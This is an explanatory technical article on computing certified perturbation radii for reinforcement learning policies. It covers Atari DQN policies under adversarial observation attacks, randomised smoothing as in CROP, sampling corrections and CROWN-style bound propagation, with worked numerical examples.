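# Computing the perturbation sizes at which a reinforcement learning policy changes its action

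## What does it mean for a perturbation to change a policy's action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes an observation of the current situation and returns an action. Many policies are neural networks, whose outputs can change in response to input changes that a person would barely notice. A policy that plays a game perfectly on clean images can lose every point on images with a little noise of the right kind.

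For each situation, certification methods compute how large a change to the observation must be before the policy could choose a different action. They then use those sizes to derive a lower bound on the policy's total reward. *CROP* (Certifying Robust Policies; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines both computations in one framework.

### A policy that plays Pong

In the Atari game Pong, for example, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The policy moves the right-hand paddle. At each discrete time step t, the game is in a *state* s_t, which in the experiments of Wu and colleagues is the screen image, 210 by 160 pixels in three colours. The policy returns an *action*, such as moving the paddle up, moving it down or leaving it alone. The game then returns a *reward* (+1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, otherwise 0) and the next state. The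 total reward for a game is therefore between −21 and +21. Certificates usually cover a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon* H.

Many policies choose their actions through a *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. A neural network trained to produce these estimates is a deep Q-network, or DQN. The policy is *greedy*, which means that it always takes the action with the highest value:

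$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the ball is approaching and the values are 0.70 for up, 0.65 for staying put and 0.20 for down (the numbers are invented). The policy moves up. Noise on the image will shift all three values a little, but the action usually stays the same. It changes only if another value exceeds the value for up. If δ is the change to the image, the action changes when π(s + δ) ≠ π(s).

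### What the attacker may do

At each step, the attacker adds a perturbation δ_t to the observation, so the policy acts on s_t + δ_t while the game continues from the true state s_t. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this setting its standard mathematical form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They illustrate it with a car that plans a route into a wall because it receives a wrong GPS position, even though nobody has tampered with its steering.

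An attacker who controls only the observations can ruin a policy. Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states in which the attacker always shows the policy the wrong state. The policy that is best on clean observations then gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random gets the same reward as before.

An attacker who could replace the image altogether would make the question trivial, so there is a limit, the perturbation size ε. Measuring size requires a norm, and two are common:

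- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

Wu and colleagues use the ℓ2 norm, requiring ‖δ_t‖₂ ≤ ε at every step. Zhang and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm. For Atari games, they scale pixels from 0 to 1 and set ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The two kinds of ε are not interchangeable. On an 84 by 84 pixel image, a common input size for Atari policies, shifting every pixel by 1/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 1/255 but an ℓ2 size of 84/255, or about 0.33.

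The attacker may also perturb every frame by up to ε. Wu and colleagues assume the worst case throughout, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not rely on the attacker's ignorance. Other work, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), gives the attacker one budget for the whole episode. The same ε then describes a much weaker attacker, because perturbing each of 200 steps by ε adds up to an ℓ2 total of ε√200, roughly 14 times ε.

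### Attacks and certificates

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) shows a DQN policy for Pong that picks a good action on the clean frame but misses the ball and loses the point when an attacker alters the frame. In one version of the attack, the best perturbation was a fake ball lower than the real one.

The *true switching radius* of a state is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the policy's chosen action. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this radius, but a failed attack gives no bound, because a better attack might have worked.

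A certificate comes from the other side. It is a computed number, the *certified radius*, that provably does not exceed the true switching radius. Below it the action stays the same whatever the attacker does, including with methods that nobody has invented yet. In symbols, with r(s) for the certified radius and ε*(s) for the true one,

$$r(s) \le \varepsilon^*(s) \le \text{size of any successful attack on } s.$$

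Knowing ε*(s) itself would be better, but it is hard to compute. Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, where the same quantity is called the minimum adversarial distortion. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that checking robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit. It also proves that for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), no efficient algorithm can come close to the minimum unless P = NP. A guaranteed lower bound takes much less computation. In small networks, the paper's bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact values and were computed more than 10,000 times faster.

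How loose a certified bound is depends on the network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares certified bounds with the smallest perturbations found by the best attack on handwritten digits. The bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained to improve their certified bounds. The comparison covers only ten images and only classifiers, so these factors do not carry over to policies, but there is no obvious reason to expect a policy's certified bounds to be tight.

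Some numbers that look like certificates are only estimates. The CLEVER score for classifiers, for instance, uses extreme value statistics to estimate a lower bound. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) distinguishes this score from certified bounds because an estimate can be too high.

The Pong experiments of Zhang and colleagues show how much an attack's results can differ from a certificate's guarantees. All three policies below score a perfect 21 on clean images. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves a perturbation in small steps. It uses ten steps and an ε of 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

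| Training | Score under attack | Share of actions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21 | 0% |
| Robust training, using PGD to find bad perturbations | 21 | 0% |
| Robust training, using certified bounds | 21 | 100% |

In the middle row, the attack failed on every run, but none of the policy's actions has a guarantee. These two measurements are not enough to determine whether a stronger attack would succeed or the policy is safe and the bounds are too loose to prove it.

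### How to read a "critical" value

The same caution applies to the main output of these methods, which is an *action radius* for each alternative action in a state. The policy provably does not choose an action when the perturbation is smaller than that action's radius. In the invented Pong state, the radius might be 0.10 for staying put and 0.30 for down. At ε = 0.05 the only possible action is up. At ε = 0.20 staying put is also possible, and from 0.30 onwards all three actions are. Wu and colleagues call the sizes at which the set of possible actions grows "critical".

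A critical value of 0.10 for staying put means that the proof excluding that action stops working at 0.10. An attacker may still be unable to make the paddle stay put with a perturbation of that size. The true switching radius might be 0.18, and the best known attack might need 0.25. Wu and colleagues describe their radii as those "required" for the policy to choose each alternative, which is right if "required" means necessary, not sufficient.

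The computed set of possible actions contains every action that an attacker can cause, and perhaps some that no attacker can. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that the worst reward over this set is a lower bound on the true worst-case reward, provided that the policy and the environment are both deterministic.

### Why a radius for each state is not enough

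Wu and colleagues separate two goals. One is a stable action: for a given state, find a size below which the choice does not change. The other is a minimum reward. Over a horizon of H steps, the total reward under attack is

$$J_\varepsilon(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t+\delta_t)),$$

where R is the reward function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Each next state follows from the true state and the action that the policy actually took. A reward certificate is a number that J_ε(π) cannot fall below, whichever perturbations of size at most ε the attacker chooses.

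If ε is smaller than every certified radius along a run, the attacker cannot change any action. In a deterministic environment, the run and its reward are then the same as they would be without the attacker, so certifying the actions also certifies the reward. Zhang and colleagues used this to guarantee the score of their best Pong policy from given starting conditions.

Once ε exceeds even one of the radii, the argument no longer holds. Suppose the paddle stays put where it would have moved up. The ball then bounces off at a different angle or goes past, and the game enters states that the clean run never visited, where the radii computed along that run do not apply. Oikarinen and colleagues object to scoring policies by their share of certified actions for this reason, since one changed action early on can push the policy onto an entirely different trajectory. Consistent with this, Qu,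 Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, defeated a DQN policy in the game Breakout by perturbing only 1% of the frames.

Other changes of action are harmless. Oikarinen and colleagues observe that switching between two actions with nearly the same Q-value is not a problem, and their training method deliberately allows it. Moments when the choice of action matters little are common in Pong. Wu and colleagues plotted the certified radius over two successive points and found the same cycle in both. The radius is low while the served ball flies towards the opponent, rises gradually after the opponent returns it, and climbs fast as the ball nears the policy's own paddle. It drops sharply when the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen.

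The smallest radii in Pong occur at moments when the choice of action hardly matters. Wu and colleagues suggest that robust training could concentrate on the vulnerable states, but in Pong a small radius seems a poor guide to which states are dangerous. Ignoring the small-radius states is not quite safe either, because a long series of changed moves could leave the paddle at the wrong end of the screen when the ball comes back. Finding out whether this happens would require following the game forward.

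An attack can even increase a policy's reward. On Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, Oikarinen and colleagues found that one policy's average reward rose from 33.2 on clean images to 33.4 under attack. That difference is about the size of the statistical error, so it proves little by itself. But their explanation is sound: the attack is designed only to change the action, and the original action was not always the best one.

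A policy can also be stable without being good. A policy that moves up regardless of the image has an infinite switching radius at every state but is useless at Pong. In a milder case, Oikarinen and colleagues trained a Freeway policy that had 100% of its actions certified at 1/255 but scored 21.75, while another with 99.8% certified scored about 33.

The reward therefore needs its own certificate, and a useful one can be hard to get. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a policy trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues on the game RoadRunner, again at a perturbation size of 1/255. About 60% of the policy's actions were certified, and it earned a reward of about 44,300 under a PGD attack. They then calculated a pessimistic reward by taking the lowest-valued action not yet ruled out at each step, and the result was zero. The policy's true worst-case reward lies between zero and about 44,300,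 which is nearly the whole range of the game.

### From classifiers to rewards

Certified radii come from work on image classifiers, and around 2018 several groups had methods fast enough for networks of useful size. These methods were easy to extend to policies, because a greedy policy with a few actions is much like a classifier with a few labels. Lütjens, Everett and How adapted the bounds from these methods to choose the action with the best guaranteed value at each state. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used similar bounds to certify individual actions.

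They wrote that where some actions lack a certificate, every possible action would have to be tried at every such state, which they judged impractical for typical tasks. Oikarinen and colleagues did carry out that exhaustive calculation, but only for the first 80 frames of Freeway. Wu and colleagues turned it into a search that starts at ε = 0 and moves up through the critical values, so that a single computation gives a reward bound for a range of perturbation sizes. They obtain the radii by averaging Q-values over random noise, so their guarantees apply to the averaged policy, not the original network.

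Later work has mostly bounded an average over whole episodes instead, without following individual actions. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean total reward, and Li and colleagues extend this to a measure that also penalises variation in the reward.

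## How is a radius computed for each alternative action by adding random noise?

One way to compute the radii is to replace each Q-value with an average, which changes more gradually. A program feeds the network thousands of copies of the same image, each with different random noise, and averages each action's Q-values. A small change to the image hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it hardly changes the averages. A theorem limits how fast the averages can change, and the program uses that limit to convert the gap between two actions' averages into a perturbation size.

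This technique, *randomised smoothing*, comes from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019. It needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. Wu and colleagues adapted it to Q-functions and named their procedure for single states CROP-LoAct.

### The smoothed policy

Let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel. The smoothed Q-function is the average

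$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[Q(s+z,a)\big],$$

and the smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average:

$$\tilde\pi(s)=\arg\max_a \tilde Q(s,a).$$

As part of the defence, the policy's operator adds noise at every step, on top of any perturbation the attacker has already added.

### How fast an average can change

Q-values come in the units of the game's score, so the proof first rescales them. Suppose that every output of the network lies between V_min and V_max. Then

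$$q_a(s)=\frac{\tilde Q(s,a)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

lies between 0 and 1. Next comes Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on the horizontal axis that has a share q of the bell curve to its left. It is 0 for q = 0.5, about 0.84 for q = 0.8 and about 1.64 for q = 0.95. Multiplying by σ gives a transformed value for each action:

$$h_a(s)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_a(s)).$$

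The method rests on one fact about h. If the observation moves by δ, the transformed value of any action changes by at most the length of δ:

$$|h_a(s+\delta)-h_a(s)|\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

For the proof, Wu and colleagues refer to Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Take σ = 1, write f for the rescaled Q-function of one action and q for its average, and let the observation move in a direction u of length 1. The average then changes at the rate

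$$u\cdot\nabla q(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(s+z)\,(u\cdot z)\big].$$

Among functions f between 0 and 1 with average q, the one whose average rises fastest equals 1 beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to u and 0 before it. Any other function has some of its value on the near side, and moving that value to the far side would make the average rise faster.

For this worst-case function, the rate is the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(q). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at q is 1 divided by the same height. Their product is 1, so Φ⁻¹(q) rises by at most 1 per unit of distance. With noise of standard deviation σ, it rises by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and the factor σ in h multiplies this limit back to 1.

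The lemma itself is sound. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves it independently by a different method, replacing the bounded function with a random one that takes only the values 0 and 1. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) had already applied it to outputs in an arbitrary range by the same rescaling, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) still uses it in the same form for a score computed from a network's internal features.

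### From the rate to a radius

Number the actions at a state by their smoothed values, so that a₁ is the best and a₂ the runner-up. Suppose that a perturbation δ makes the smoothed policy choose the action ranked k+1 instead of a₁. Three inequalities must then hold:

$$h_{a_1}(s)-h_{a_1}(s+\delta)\le\|\delta\|_2,$$
$$h_{a_{k+1}}(s+\delta)-h_{a_{k+1}}(s)\le\|\delta\|_2,$$
$$h_{a_1}(s+\delta)\le h_{a_{k+1}}(s+\delta).$$

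The top two are the lemma, applied to each action. The last says that the alternative has caught up. Adding all three gives h_{a₁}(s) − h_{a_{k+1}}(s) ≤ 2‖δ‖₂, so δ must have at least the size

$$r^k=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_{k+1})\Big],$$

where q₁ and q_{k+1} are the rescaled averages of the two actions. This is the action radius of the action ranked k+1. Wu and colleagues state the case k = 1 as their Theorem 1, which gives the certified radius of the state. Their Theorem 4 covers every k, and its proof is a single sentence: replace a₂ with a_{k+1}.

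Because the actions are sorted by value, the radii never decrease as k increases. If ε is smaller than r^k, no action below the top k can match the value of a₁, so the possible-action set contains only the top k actions. The other actions may still change order among themselves, but this does not matter, because the policy never takes an action with a lower value than a₁. At ε = r^k, a₁ and the alternative with that radius could tie, and the algorithm counts the alternative as possible.

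The bound is loose for two reasons. First, the factor ½ allows for a perturbation that both lowers the best action's value and raises the alternative's value at the maximum rate. No single perturbation does both if the two values depend on different parts of the image. Second, the lemma allows for Q-functions that jump from one end of their range to the other at a flat boundary, and most Q-functions are presumably less extreme. When there are only two actions and their values swap in this way, the radius exactly equals the distance to the boundary, whatever σ is.

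### An example with three actions

Suppose the Q-values lie between 0 and 10, σ is 0.5, and the smoothed values are 8 for moving up, 6 for staying put and 3 for moving down. The rescaled values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and Φ⁻¹ turns them into 0.842, 0.253 and −0.524. The radii are therefore

$$r^1=0.25\times(0.842-0.253)\approx 0.147,\qquad r^2=0.25\times(0.842+0.524)\approx 0.342.$$

There is a simpler way to get a radius, which shows what Φ⁻¹ contributes. Wu and colleagues also prove that the smoothed Q-function itself changes by at most

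$$L=\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

per unit of distance. Dividing each gap by 2L gives radii of only 0.063 and 0.157. The difference grows with the gap. Salman and colleagues note that, with σ = 1, the simpler radius can never exceed about 0.63, while the radius from Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the gap approaches the full range. They add that the two agree for small gaps. With the constants as stated, though, the radius from Φ⁻¹ is at least twice as large even then, because L is twice as large as it needs to be.

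### Correcting for a finite sample

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly. Wu and colleagues draw m = 10,000 noisy copies of each state and use the sample average, which will be a little too high or too low. They allow for the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent values from a bounded range. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average is not below the sample average by more than

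$$\Delta=(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

and the same margin applies in the other direction. They use α = 0.05. In the example, the margin is 10 × √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.122.

The algorithm then pessimistically lowers the best action's value by Δ, raises the alternative's by Δ, and puts the results into the formula. The value for up becomes 7.878, and the alternatives' values become 6.122 and 3.122. The radii fall from 0.147 and 0.342 to about 0.128 and 0.322.

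If the gap is smaller than 2Δ, the two confidence intervals overlap and the samples are not enough to tell which action is better. Suppose staying put had a smoothed value of 7.9 instead of 6. The gap of 0.1 is less than 0.245, so there is no positive radius. Wu and colleagues call the radius "undefined" in the procedure for single states, but set it to zero in the search over trajectories, so the search has to explore both actions even at ε = 0. Separating 8 from 7.9 would take about 60,000 samples, because the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

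Wu and colleagues treat 5% as the chance of error for a whole state, but each radius uses two bounds that may each fail with a probability of 5%, so together they guarantee only 90% confidence. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among the bounds. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses it for classifiers. Dividing 5% among the three bounds in the example raises the margin to 0.143 and lowers the radii slightly, to 0.125 and 0.319. This correction covers only one state, and the chances of error accumulate when a search visits many.

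Hoeffding's inequality is also very conservative. It uses only the range, so its margin must hold even if the Q-values are 0 for half of the noisy copies and 10 for the other half. If the standard deviation across copies were 1, the margin of 0.122 would be about twelve times the standard error of the average. For such cases, *Enhanced Estimation Techniques* recommends the empirical Bernstein inequality, which estimates the spread from the samples. The table applies its standard form to the example, assuming a standard deviation of 1.

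| How the radii are obtained | Staying put | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler bound from L, exact averages | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Φ⁻¹, exact averages | 0.147 | 0.342 |
| Φ⁻¹, Hoeffding, 5% per bound | 0.128 | 0.322 |
| Φ⁻¹, Hoeffding, 5% divided by three | 0.125 | 0.319 |
| Φ⁻¹, empirical Bernstein, 5% per bound | 0.142 | 0.336 |

The theorem applies to a policy that uses exact averages, but the policy in use estimates them from a fresh sample at every step, including the steps under attack. If a perturbation is almost as large as the radius, the two highest averages at the attacked observation may be nearly equal, and sampling error could still change the action. Smoothed classifiers can return no answer when the result is too close. Wu and colleagues drop this option because a policy has to act at every step, so their policy takes the action with the highest sample average whether or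 not it has a certificate.

### When nobody knows the range

The formula requires a lower bound V_min and an upper bound V_max on the network's outputs. A classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but a Q-network's outputs have no such limits, so Wu and colleagues estimate the bounds from Q-values recorded over a number of games. They then clip the outputs, replacing any value above V_max with V_max and any value below V_min with V_min.

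An estimated range that is too wide makes the radii smaller, because the same gap between action values becomes a smaller share of the range and the sampling margin grows. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with smoothed values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 samples. With a range from −10 to 10, the radius is 0.007. With a range from −3.5 to 3.5, it is 0.086, about twelve times as large. Much of this difference is due to the small sample. With the 10,000 samples that Wu and colleagues use, the same formula gives 0.035 and 0.138, a factor of about four.

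CROP clips the outputs to the estimated range before averaging them, so the theorem applies however poor the estimate is. Sun and colleagues also warn that a range that is too narrow leads to radii that are too large, and they consider this likely in practice because nobody can check every state. Their warning would be right if CROP averaged the raw outputs, as in the formula they attribute to it.

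Clipping Q-values to a narrow range can change which action the policy chooses. If V_max were 5 in the example with three actions, nearly all the values for moving up and staying put would be clipped to 5. The gap between the two actions would almost vanish, and the policy might choose between them differently. The certificate holds only for a policy that clips its Q-values in the same way when it plays.

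Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by counting votes. For each noisy copy, the action with the highest Q-value gets 1 and all others get 0. The averages are shares of the vote, which lie between 0 and 1 without any estimate. The formula for the radius stays the same, but voting can give much larger radii when one action wins consistently but modestly. For example, if moving up won 95% of the votes and staying put won the other 5%, the radius at σ = 0.5 would be 0.82 before the sampling correction.

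However, voting ignores how much the actions' Q-values differ. An action that is slightly better on 60% of the copies and disastrous on the rest wins the vote despite having a lower average Q-value. Sun and colleagues report larger radii than CROP's, but they also train an extra network to remove the noise, so the improvement does not come from voting alone.

Votes also allow better statistical methods. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the standard confidence interval for vote shares is wider than necessary and gives an optimal replacement. It also describes procedures that stop sampling once there is enough data to decide whether a radius exceeds a chosen size. A reward bound at one fixed ε would need only this yes-or-no answer at each state.

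With many actions, the winning action may have less than half of the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares two radii for this case. The simpler one groups all the other actions together and certifies nothing when the winner has half of the votes or fewer. The other uses the vote shares of the top two actions, as CROP's formula does with Q-values. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25% and σ = 0.5, it gives a radius of about 0.10. This second radius requires more careful statistics because the shares depend on one another.

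### How much noise to add

The formula contains σ as a factor, which makes the radii larger as noise increases. But more noise also hides the features that distinguish a good action from a bad one, which moves the averages closer together and makes the radii smaller. Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the smoothness of the Q-function and the margin between its top two actions.

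As a toy example, suppose the observation is a single number x. The Q-value of moving up is 1 when x is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The Q-value of staying put is 0 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 otherwise. At x = 0 the original policy moves up, and its true switching radius is 1. With 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, smoothing gives the following results.

| σ | Smoothed value of moving up | Certified radius |
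|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none: the smoothed policy stays put |

In the top rows of the table, the sampling correction limits the radius. It keeps every rescaled value at least 0.0122 away from 0 and 1, so no radius can exceed about 2.25σ, however clear the choice is. Taking a hundred times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 3σ. In the lower rows, the noise often pushes x out of the interval where moving up is right. By σ = 1.5 this happens more than half the time, and the smoothed policy chooses a different action.

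The random noise is much larger than the deliberate perturbations it protects against. On an 84 by 84 pixel image, noise with standard deviation σ has a typical ℓ2 size of 84σ, about 37 times the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify. A network therefore needs to cope with this much noise to get a certificate.

How much noise a policy tolerates depends on the game and on how the policy was trained. Wu and colleagues scale pixels from 0 to 1 and try values of σ from 0.001 to 4. In Pong, 0.01 to 0.03 suits almost all of the policies. On Freeway, the best value is about 0.1 for ordinary training and 1.0 for Oikarinen and colleagues' method, where the radius peaks at 1.6 before declining at larger σ. For both versions of Zhang and colleagues' method, the radius is still growing at σ = 4. Noise of that size swamps the image, so a policy that plays well under it probably depends little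 on the image's details, which makes its large radius less impressive.

Training can also directly widen the gap between actions' Q-values. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) derives essentially the same radius for a single state and builds a training method around it. For each noisy observation, the method adds a penalty whenever the best Q-value exceeds the runner-up by less than a set amount. Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate Q-values. The method therefore trains a second network with ordinary Q-learning, and the first learns to imitate the second network's choices while the penalty widens the gaps.

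A wider gap increases CROP's radius only if the gap grows relative to the range. Doubling every Q-value doubles both the gap and the range, so the radius stays the same. Wang and colleagues report up to twice the certified average return of earlier methods, but return is measured over whole episodes, so this result doesn't show how much the radius increases at a single state.

### Which policy the radius describes

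These radii apply only to the smoothed policy and imply nothing about the original network at the same state. Suppose the network chooses to move down in a very thin layer of observations right next to s, and to move up everywhere else nearby. Hardly any noisy copies fall in the layer, so it barely changes the averages or the certified radius. But an attacker could make the original network move down with a tiny perturbation.

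To benefit from the certificate, the operator has to run the smoothed policy, which takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues' smoothed policy uses 10,000 evaluations for every decision, and that many evaluations at a single state took between 2 and 9 seconds on their graphics cards.

The smoothed policy may also play worse. Sun and colleagues averaged rewards over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, normalised so that an ordinary DQN scores 1. Smoothing that DQN without further training reduced its clean reward to 0.42, and the rewards of three robustly trained policies fell from 0.87–0.95 to 0.25–0.35. But Wu and colleagues found no loss on Freeway for the robustly trained policies even at σ = 4, so the loss seems to vary greatly between games. Sun and colleagues also train an extra network to remove the noise before the input reaches the Q-network. This brought the ordinary DQN's reward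 back to 0.99, and the certificate covers the two networks together.

Tests of a smoothed policy must also account for the noise, because an attack designed for the original network may fail against the smoothed one and make it look safer than it is. Sun and colleagues modified the PGD attack to add random noise while searching for a perturbation. Against their own smoothed policies, the standard attack reduced the reward by 23.6% on average and the modified attack by 61.8%. On Freeway, the standard attack lowered the score from 34 to 32, and the modified attack lowered it to 6.6.

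Some researchers compute the certificate but run the original network. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains policies that steer several agents to their destinations. Smoothing these policies with σ = 0.10 reduced their success rate without an attacker to about 65%. The paper therefore reports the certified radii only as a check on how smooth the trained policies are, and recommends using the policies without the noise, which leaves them with no guarantee.

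## How can the radii be found for the original network, without random noise?

A program that can read the network's weights can use *bound propagation* to calculate how far each Q-value can move. It starts with all observations within ε of the current one. It then computes the lowest and highest values that each unit could take, layer by layer, until it reaches the Q-values. If the lowest possible value of the chosen action is above the highest possible value of an alternative, no perturbation of size ε can make the policy choose that alternative. This result applies to the original network and has no sampling error.

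### Interval bounds on a small network

Suppose that an observation has just two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and that a network with invented weights has two hidden units:

$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad h_i=\max(0,z_i).$$

The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. There are two actions:

$$Q(\text{up})=h_1+h_2,\qquad Q(\text{stay})=0.5\,h_1+0.2.$$

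On the clean observation the values are 1.2 for up and 0.7 for staying put, so the policy moves up.

If the attacker can shift each pixel by up to 0.2 (an ℓ∞ perturbation), x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Their sum z₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and their difference z₂ between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After the ReLU, h₁ is between 0.6 and 1.4, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.6. The value of moving up is therefore between 0.6 and 2.0, and the value of staying put is between 0.5 and 0.9. These ranges overlap, so the program cannot rule out staying put.

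The limits are valid but loose. The output for moving up could fall to 0.6 only if z₁ and z₂ were both at their lowest, which is impossible because z₁ is lowest when x₂ is 0.2 and z₂ is lowest when x₂ is 0.6. The true minimum is 0.8. Interval bounds don't account for units sharing inputs, and in a deep network the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, tracks how each unit depends on the pixels. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on a unit's input z.

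- If both limits are positive, the ReLU simply returns z, and both lines equal z.
- If both are negative, the ReLU returns 0, and so do both lines.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is *undecided*. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is az for some slope a between 0 and 1. CROWN sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

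In the small network, only the second unit is undecided. Its lower line is z₂ and its upper line is 0.75(z₂ + 0.2). Substituting these gives

$$2x_1\;\le\;Q(\text{up})\;\le\;1.75\,x_1+0.25\,x_2+0.15.$$

On the left, x₂ has cancelled out. The value of moving up now lies between 0.8 and 1.7, compared with a true range of 0.8 to 1.6.

In a larger network, the program makes the same substitution at every layer, working back from the output to the pixels. It ends up with a linear function w·x + b that never exceeds the Q-value. The minimum of this function over all observations within ε of s is

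$$w\cdot s+b-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where p is the norm that limits the attacker. For an ℓ∞ attacker, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 attacker it is their ordinary length. One method therefore covers both norms.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, requires the two lines that bound each ReLU to have the same slope. On large image classifiers, CROWN's certified radii were 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and took roughly twice as long to compute.

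### Comparing two actions directly

Even with linear bounds, the program cannot rule out staying put at ε = 0.2, because the lowest value of moving up is 0.8 and the highest value of staying put is 0.9. But these two extremes occur at different images, the first at x₁ = 0.4 and the second at x₁ = 0.8.

The solution is to treat the difference between the two Q-values as a single output and bound that. Subtracting one action's final-layer weights from the other's gives

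$$Q(\text{up})-Q(\text{stay})=0.5\,h_1+h_2-0.2\;\ge\;1.5\,x_1-0.5\,x_2-0.2\;\ge\;0.1.$$

The difference is always positive, so no perturbation of size 0.2 can make the policy choose to stay in place. Zhang and colleagues certify actions this way.

Many Atari policies use a "dueling" network, which calculates each Q-value as the value of the state plus an advantage for the action. The value of the state is the same for every action, so it cancels out when Q-values are compared. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore bound only the advantages.

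### The possible-action set

With several actions, a program needs a rule for deciding which ones remain possible. Write Q̲(a, ε) and Q̄(a, ε) for the computed lower and upper limits on the Q-value of action a. Oikarinen and colleagues keep every action whose upper limit reaches the highest lower limit:

$$\Gamma_\varepsilon(s)=\{a:\overline Q(a,\varepsilon)\ge\max_b\underline Q(b,\varepsilon)\}.$$

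If an action fails this test, some other action has a higher Q-value at every observation in the region, so the greedy policy never takes the failing action there. Even if an action passes, an attacker may be unable to make the policy take it.

Critical sizes follow directly. Suppose that the Q-values are 8 for moving up, 6 for staying put and 3 for moving down, and that all three limits widen by 10ε in each direction. The highest lower limit is 8 − 10ε. Staying put becomes possible when

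$$6+10\varepsilon=8-10\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\quad\varepsilon=0.10,$$

and moving down becomes possible when 3 + 10ε = 8 − 10ε, at ε = 0.25. The possible-action set contains one action below 0.10, two from there up to 0.25, and three from 0.25 onwards.

In a real network, the limits widen at different rates for different actions, so the actions may not become possible in order of their Q-values. If the upper limit for moving down rose by 60ε, moving down would become possible at an ε of about 0.07, before staying put does. The smoothing radii of Wu and colleagues always follow the order of the smoothed values, because their formula assumes the same maximum rate of change for every action.

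### Finding the critical size by bisection

The last example was easy because the limits widened at a constant rate. In general the rate depends on ε, because a larger region leaves more units undecided and the slopes of the lines depend on l and u, which change with ε. An explicit formula for the radius is therefore hard to obtain, so CROWN uses *bisection*. It tries a size, increases it if the proof succeeds and decreases it if the proof fails.

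In the small network, the bound on the difference is 0.5 − 2ε. The proof succeeds at ε = 0.2 and fails at 0.4. It fails again at the midpoint, 0.3. At 0.25 the bound is zero, which counts as a failure, and at 0.225 the proof succeeds. The trials then approach 0.25 from below, and the program returns the largest size at which the proof succeeded. Stopping early gives a smaller but still valid radius.

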